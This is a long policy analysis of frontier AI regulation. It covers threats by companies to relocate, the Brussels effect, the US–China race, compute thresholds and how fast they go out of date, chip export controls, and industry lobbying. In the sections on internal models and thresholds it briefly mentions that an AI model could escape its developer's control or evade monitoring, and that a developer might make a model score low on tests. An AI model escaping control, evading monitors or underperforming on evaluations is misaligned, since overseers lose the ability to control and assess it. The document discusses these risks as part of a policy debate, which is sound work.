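California's SB 1047 drew similar warnings in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Dario Amodei of Anthropic dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theatre and negotiating leverage. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the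 warnings were never tested.

The next dispute was about OpenAI's corporate structure. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The state's attorney general let the restructuring proceed that October, after winning several concessions and a commitment that OpenAI would stay. By 2026 OpenAI was endorsing the state safety laws as the basis for a national standard, which suggests it was not about to leave California to escape them.

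These threats have a poor record, but that record covers only rules that governments adopted. A legislature is likely to soften or drop a rule harsh enough to drive companies out, as happened with SB 1047. Companies do sometimes carry out a threat to withdraw a product. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, after a new law required it to pay publishers, and was still blocking it two years later. Meta earned little from news, so it could afford to give it up. A frontier developer that pulled its main model out of Europe would lose much more.

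### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU more often than they have left it:

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
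| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | – |

Safety rules had little to do with these delays. Ireland's privacy regulator held up Google's Bard and Meta's assistant, and Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta withheld the Llama models, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, after all of these dates.

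A late release can also be part of complying with a rule rather than escaping it. Google gave Bard's users more information and more control over their data before launching it in Europe. The Llama case is closer to an escape, though an odd one, because the licence stopped European developers from using the models directly while Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them.

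### When one market's rule becomes the global standard

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies apply an EU rule to their business worldwide, even though no other government requires it. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that this happens when five conditions hold. The market must be too big to abandon, its regulators must be able to enforce the rule, and the rule must be stricter than others. The rule must also protect people who can't easily move elsewhere, which is usually true of consumers. Finally, making separate versions of the product must cost a company more than making one that meets the strictest standard.

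The last condition often decides what a developer does. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $400 million a year in Europe before the cost of a new rule. Meeting the rule everywhere would cost $100 million and building a separate European version would cost $150 million, so the developer meets the rule everywhere. But if the rule also bans a feature that earns $300 million outside Europe, that raises the cost of meeting it everywhere to $400 million, and the developer builds the separate version. It withdraws from Europe only if both options cost more than the European market is worth.

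Apple has responded to some EU laws by changing its products worldwide and to others by changing them only in the EU. After the EU passed a law requiring a common charging port, Apple switched iPhones to that port worldwide in 2023. When another EU law made it allow rival app stores, it allowed them only in the EU, because its own store is very profitable elsewhere. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from an agreement with its Irish subsidiary to one with the American parent company, which meant the law would not cover them.

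The AI rules that matter most for catastrophic risk are also the hardest to follow in only one region. A developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost, and a test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon gives the same result in Paris and in Texas. Protection against theft has to cover every copy of the model. A company can more easily switch off a feature or change a consent form for one region. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that companies, particularly large American technology companies, would follow parts of the AI Act outside the EU too.

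This works only while companies want to sell in the market with strict rules. It doesn't affect a developer that has no plans to sell there, so the worry about foreign rivals remains.

### What keeps developers in place

An annual audit is unlikely to make a frontier developer move abroad, because its staff and data centres are hard to relocate. Frontier developers depend on specialised staff, many of whom live around San Francisco and have friends, partners and children there. Developers also need many chips and about as much electricity as a city. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an article by a law professor at Peking University, cites an OpenAI estimate that a five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion.

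Developers can shift their training abroad by putting their next data centres there, without moving the old ones. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, three quarters of a developer's capacity at any time is less than a year old, so a developer could move most of its training within a year or two. The staff needn't move, because engineers in San Francisco can run a training job on another continent.

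The Gulf states are eager to host AI data centres, and they have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Building there may weaken California's control over a developer more than the federal government's, because exporting the most advanced chips requires a US licence, and the federal government can attach conditions to it.

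Regulation is only one reason to move, and perhaps a minor one. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but the warning concerned a shortage of electricity. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering a move doesn't commit a founder to making it, and the industry group that ran the survey linked departures to shortages of skilled staff and of capital for growing companies.

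### The argument about China

Some opponents of AI rules argue that the rules would help foreign rivals even if no developer moved abroad. American laws don't bind a Chinese company that trains and deploys its models in China. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese developers will narrow the gap and may take the lead. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that America will beat China by out-innovating it, rather than by adopting "European-style regulations".

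A country that loses the lead in AI might never regain it. If AI systems can do most of the work of building better ones, a country that is a few months ahead could use those systems to extend its lead. It might gain a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, intelligence and weapons, and could then set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values".

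Someone who cares only about safety could accept this argument too. If the Chinese government would be less careful, American restraint makes a catastrophe more likely. A comfortable lead also gives a country time to stop and fix a dangerous problem, which it may feel it can't do if its rival is level with it. So going fast now might allow a careful developer to slow down later, when it matters most.

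The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows developers. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China keeps its present pace. A rule that slowed American developers by 1% would set them back less than four days a year, so the lead would last about fifty years. If the rule slowed them by a quarter, the lead would be gone in two years. The state laws look much closer to the first case, since testing costs a leading company around 0.1% to 1% of what it spends on training. A long national pause would be like the second case or worse.

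China's pace might also change. Catching up is easier than leading because followers can copy methods that others have shown to work. If Chinese developers learn from American models, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, and the offset share would be negative. But Chinese developers might also win customers from American companies and spend the revenue on more computing power.

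### Replies from *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri doubts that a lead in AI would last long enough to be worth much. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

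If a lead is worth little because it disappears so quickly, there is less reason to give up safety to keep it. But a narrow gap also means that a rule that slows development by only a few months would be enough to put China in front. The past may also be a bad guide if AI starts to automate research, which is the situation that most concerns people who make the argument about China.

The second reply is that China regulates AI too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu, the country's main search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it, a longer delay than Bard faced in Europe. The process then got faster, and most leading Chinese models cleared it within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services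 had registered.

So Chinese companies face AI rules too. Chinese developers also closed most of the gap on Chatbot Arena while these rules were in force, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any binding rule makes a country lose the race. However, the Chinese rules mainly control what chatbots tell the public. They don't require a company to slow down, and they don't cover models it uses only internally. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing dropped a stricter licensing requirement from the draft because it wanted the industry to grow. The rules show that the Chinese government is willing and able to restrict AI companies, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would restrain their most capable models.

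Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. The evidence for this comes mostly from other industries. In one British scheme, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding. But the scheme was a service that firms applied to join, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of imposing a duty on an unwilling frontier developer.

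### When a state would rather pause

A different reply starts from the premise that states are selfish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are each trying to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

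A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

and it will pause even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^B − 1)q − 1

Here r is the 15% risk from racing, and q is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. B, the boost from racing, is r divided by σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is higher, the result depends more on luck, and a state gains less by cutting corners.

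Take a level race, where q is 0.5, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If C is 1, the expected payoff from racing is 0.57, compared with 0.5 from pausing, so the state races. If C is 2, the payoff from racing falls to 0.45 and the state pauses. The formulas put the switch at about 1.6, and at other values for the settings that the paper explores:

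| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The states race when C is below both numbers in a row and pause when it is above both. When C is between the two, each state does what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off pausing, but neither wants to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues call this case the world of Trust.

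In an unequal race, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which is what people who worry about China fear. This happens, for example, when W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2 and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62%, but the leader accepts this because the probability of catastrophe falls by more than half, from 15% to about 6%.

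The model makes pausing look more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. That is closer to an agreement to develop slowly than to the open-ended ban that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in October 2025. (Two of the paper's seven authors work with the institute.) If nobody could win during a moratorium, each state would compare racing with the value of life without superintelligence, which the model does not include.

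Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, but that governments are taking the consequences of losing control more seriously. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

The size of W may be easier to argue about than the size of C. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't give a country a reliable way to destroy or block a rival's nuclear weapons. If so, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion, and W is below 1. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects the winner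 to take everything will race as if W were 1.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on two AI measures when they met in Washington in September 2026. Under one of the eight points in the Chinese text, Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet lists the same two commitments. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other.

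The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how this would work.

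The September texts don't limit how capable a model either country may build, or how fast. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So the agreements don't remove the incentive to race. An incident channel could still help a little in a world like the one Roussel and colleagues call Trust, by making it less likely that one government mistakes an accident for an attack.

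A limit on development would need much more, because each country would have to check that the other was complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is badly suited to traditional arms control. Civilian and military systems are often the same, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

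## What happens when a rule relies on a number that developers can stay under?

Checking what an AI system can do requires access to the system, and often to its developer's secrets. Counting the computation used to train it is much easier, so the American state laws and the strictest part of the EU's AI Act both start from a compute threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, a model falls under the rule if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). In the EU, the threshold is 10^25. A developer that can build an equally dangerous model with less computation may stay outside the rule without moving abroad or hiding anything.

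### Why laws count operations

Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations times the number of parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion fragments therefore takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many developers were using in 2024, for about three months.

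A company has to plan a large training run well in advance, so it knows before it starts whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. Larger runs also tend to produce more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses these advantages and computer scientist Sara Hooker's warning that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", but a relatively easy one to measure.

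The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. The provider can then argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results and number of users.

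California's law has no such backstop. Legislators amended the bill to exclude all models below the threshold and to remove the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covered, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but only the legislature can act on them.

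### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to do the same with less. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes, because the models within each generation share the same training methods. This showed how much extra computation helps on its own: 0.168 points each time computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models gained another 0.297 points a year that extra computation didn't explain. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

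e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The table applies this rate to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today. It also shows the threefold rate from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the twentyfold rate that Ho and colleagues got from the Llama 3.1 models alone.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Months until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
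| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 |

At the sixfold rate, the capability drops below the American threshold almost at once and below the EU's in the second year. But the rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, and they are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

As budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2025), the law firm Orrick said it expected more models to cross California's threshold over time. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

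So a threshold can come to cover too many models and too few at the same time. Which problem is worse depends on what makes a model dangerous. If any model that can help someone design a virus is dangerous, the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient. If the main danger comes from models that are ahead of everyone's defences, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs.

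### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law on frontier models applies only above that number, so it appears to leave out most of a leading developer's 2026 models.

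A difference in counting doesn't seem to explain the result. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. Its threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below California's threshold but well above the EU's.

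Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov argued that its largest models probably exceed that threshold. If so, the company must publish a safety framework for those models, but the law doesn't require the framework to cover its smaller ones. Anthropic has generally published safety reports on smaller models anyway, so the public may have lost little so far, but a developer that cared less about safety could stop publishing them.

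### A response to the law, or ordinary progress?

Only changes that developers make because of the rule count as policy resistance and towards the offset share. Efficiency gains that would have happened anyway reduce the rule's direct effect instead, because they leave fewer models above the threshold.

Suppose companies release ten models in a year that are capable enough to worry a regulator. Better methods have already brought six of them under the threshold, so the law would cover four. One developer then trims its training run to avoid the law, which leaves three. The offset share is one quarter, because avoidance removed one of the four models the law would have covered. Comparing three with ten would give seven tenths, which wrongly attributes the effect of better methods to the law.

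Most of the evidence points to ordinary progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match a landmark image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, before any law had a compute threshold. Using less computation also saves developers money, whatever the law requires. Simon Willison (2025) quoted a note in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic told him this in early 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53.

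The timing isn't decisive, because President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used 10^26 as a reporting threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic also recommended cutting the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A company designing its models to avoid the law would be unlikely to recommend a stricter limit.

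Better evidence could come from the sizes of training runs. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. If developers were avoiding SB 53, we would expect many runs at about 0.9 × 10^26 operations and few or none just above 10^26. Anthropic wrote that many of its models used "considerably less", which doesn't fit that pattern. But it hasn't published a figure for each model, and researchers would need those figures from every large developer.

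They could also check whether developers are shifting to computation that a law doesn't count. California's definition doesn't explicitly cover the computation used to generate artificial training data, or to train a larger model whose answers are then used to train a smaller one. If developers used these methods most heavily for models close to the threshold, the law would probably be part of the reason.

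A limit with higher stakes would give developers more reason to look for ways around it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

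According to Radar Digital, Kaplan sees the same weakness in a limit on pretraining alone, warning that it could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. This shift would be policy resistance, and the limit could backfire if the extra reinforcement learning made models dangerous enough.

### Chip export controls

The United States has also used numerical thresholds to limit which AI chips companies can sell to China. The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast at calculation and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Nvidia had no reason to slow down its own products except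 the rule. A year after the first rule, the government changed the measure so that the rule covered these chips too.

More efficient training is harder to classify. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow connections, which was a response to the controls. But American companies were also cutting their training costs. Amodei, who supports the controls, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with this trend.

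Chinese chip making also has more than one cause. Beijing was subsidising the industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed about that many chips in Memphis.

Smuggling is disobedience rather than policy resistance, but it also reduces the effect of the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

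Judging by prices, the controls had an effect despite all this. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that smuggled servers with Nvidia's latest chips sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. Buyers would not pay that premium if they could easily get legal or domestic chips that were good enough.

The shortage continued into January 2026. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Chinese companies had ordered over two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, according to Reuters, after Trump agreed to allow their sale. These orders are further evidence of a shortage, but they make later figures harder to interpret, because any growth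 in China's computing power may partly reflect looser controls.

A shortage of chips mostly delays a capability rather than preventing it. If new methods improve efficiency sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power needs about 15 months to match what the rival can do today, provided it learns those methods as they appear. These efficiency gains are also a problem for any treaty that depends on monitoring data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the amount of computing power under monitoring has to grow, or be large from the start, because ever smaller data centres become sufficient for the same capability.

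backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements. Nesov replied that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut that to a third, a country would still need 10^26 operations to match it in secret. The original figure and the reduction are both guesses, but a training run of 10^26 operations is still hard to hide.

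### Models that stay inside the company

A rule can also depend on whether a developer has released a model. In California, a developer must post a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Other duties apply earlier, because the law covers a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts these summaries from public records requests. The EU's duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the market, so a model it uses only for its own research can fall outside them.

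The public often can't use the best models. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An unreleased model can still be dangerous, since it might help build a stronger successor, escape its developer's control or be stolen.

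There is little sign that the laws caused this. Developers have always tested models before releasing them, and the November model was at most five weeks old when Kaplan published the charts. Having to post a report is also too small a burden to justify keeping a valuable product off the market. But a rule that delayed releases by six months might lead developers to use their best models internally for longer. The public would be exposed to each model later, while the company's research continued at nearly full speed. To detect this, a researcher would need to know how long each developer used its models internally before and after the rule took effect.

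That information is hard to get. The evaluator METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Anthropic has since proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk assessors.

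### Keeping the threshold as a first filter

Developers publish far more models than any regulator could examine, and nearly all of them are harmless. A compute threshold is an easy way to select which models to examine, and regulators can then use capability tests to decide which of those need strict safeguards. Capability tests are harder to use for the initial selection. A developer can run them only once a model exists, possibly after months of internal use, and a low score might mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

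The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out criteria for California's yearly review that favour definitions a developer can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. A computation threshold does well on both criteria, but somebody has to keep it up to date. Anthropic's proposed cut to a tenth of the current threshold would last about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold one.

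A formula that lowered the threshold automatically would be risky because the rate of efficiency gains is so uncertain. After two years, the right threshold would still be 10^26 with no efficiency gain, but 4 × 10^22 with a fiftyfold gain each year. The lower figure is enough to train only a small model and is within reach of many universities.

California could lower its threshold without burdening universities or start-ups, because its heaviest duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Few companies would give up revenue to stay below that number. But the revenue test misses a company that develops a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product.

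New York's legislature tried to close a different gap. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 also covered a model trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million.

In November 2026 California's government recommended going beyond a threshold by setting baseline state standards and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing during development would cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic proposes looking at what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the next model's development AI is doing. A developer could still try to score low on such tests, but it would find it harder to make a useful model that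 scores low on all three.

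## Does political pressure weaken AI rules or tighten them?

California's compute threshold will stay where it is unless state legislators change it, and AI companies and their critics are both lobbying them. Lobbying differs from other responses to a rule because it can change the rule itself, sometimes before the rule takes effect.

Two feedback loops connect AI's growth to politics. The lobbying loop is a reinforcing loop, like the log fire. AI companies spend part of their growing revenue on politics, legislators delay or narrow safety rules, and the companies grow faster. The backlash loop is a balancing loop, like the thermostat. More capable AI causes more incidents, which alarm the public, and politicians pass stricter rules that slow the companies down.

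### A model for pausing AI

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, put both loops into a system dynamics model for pausing AI. The model's bottom layer, "Reality", contains the technology and the market. Reality feeds into "Perception", which covers present and future harms. Perception feeds into "Response", where public concern, activism and industry influence shape regulation. Regulation then slows development in Reality.

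In the model, AI capabilities speed up their own growth by providing better tools and attracting investment. Safety research benefits from better AI too, but it has to keep up with more powerful systems. Harm makes the public angry, and anger leads to regulation. Activists speed up that last step, while companies with money at stake obstruct it.

The team also built a much smaller model with only two parts, a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that grows in response to the gap between them. Two equations reproduce the behaviour the team describes:

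dC/dt = a(C − L) and dL/dt = b(C − L)

C is the capacity, L is the limiter, a is how fast the capacity accelerates, and b is how fast the gap produces new limits. If b/a is below 1, the capacity keeps growing exponentially. At exactly 1 it grows in a straight line, and above 1 it levels off. The table assumes the capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0, and the capacity would double every six months without a limiter.

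| Ratio (b/a) | Capacity after two years | Capacity in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limiter) | 16 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 7 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.8 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

A ratio slightly above 1 still allows a lot of growth. It is also hard to detect, because capacity after two years is almost the same at a ratio of 1.1 as at 1.

The full model has the same weakness as Forrester's model of a city, because the team chose its links and parameters. When the model produced an outcome that seemed implausible, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a good way to find a muddled assumption, but it means a plausible outcome isn't evidence that the assumptions are right. The team also hasn't done a sensitivity analysis, which would show whether the results hold when the parameters change. The team thinks the work is mainly valuable because it makes people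 spell out what they think causes what.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI warned that people would leave the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security".

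That reason doesn't explain SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. It also covers only the largest models, but it requires no safety tests, audits or shutdown mechanism. For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training computation, which is $50 million if that computation cost $500 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry's lobbying weakened SB 53 as well.

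Lobbying probably wasn't the only influence. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics, who emphasized transparency. It is also hard to say how much of the original bill's effect the industry cancelled. SB 1047 would be the natural baseline, but sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so using it may overstate the share cancelled.

### The EU's postponement

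The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. That November the European Commission proposed moving the start to December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. EU governments and the European Parliament accepted the delay in 2026.

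The standards were late, so the Commission might have proposed a delay even without lobbying. The executives had also asked it to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025. The postponement therefore did little to weaken the Act's provisions on catastrophic risk.

### Federal moves against state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Republicans were looking for another way to pass a similar measure that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress didn't pass one.

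President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, arguing that a clutter of state rules was too risky in the race with China. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) explains that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The order also threatened to withhold federal grants, including broadband money. By June 2026, the White House had given no sign of suing a state under the order or withholding money from one. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and the Illinois audit law passed almost unanimously.

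OpenAI wanted a national approach. In 2025 it argued that separate state rules would cause confusion and be too costly to comply with (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). This is a reasonable complaint about fifty different laws, but a ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them would have left developers with hardly any binding safety rules in the United States.

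Proposals to override state AI laws have since become weaker. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a House bill that would have overridden these laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte hasn't formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place. So do two other new bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

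### Election spending

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). They followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to help its allies and defeat candidates who wanted to regulate it.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that it was urgent to get the rules right because "it is still the early innings of the technology".

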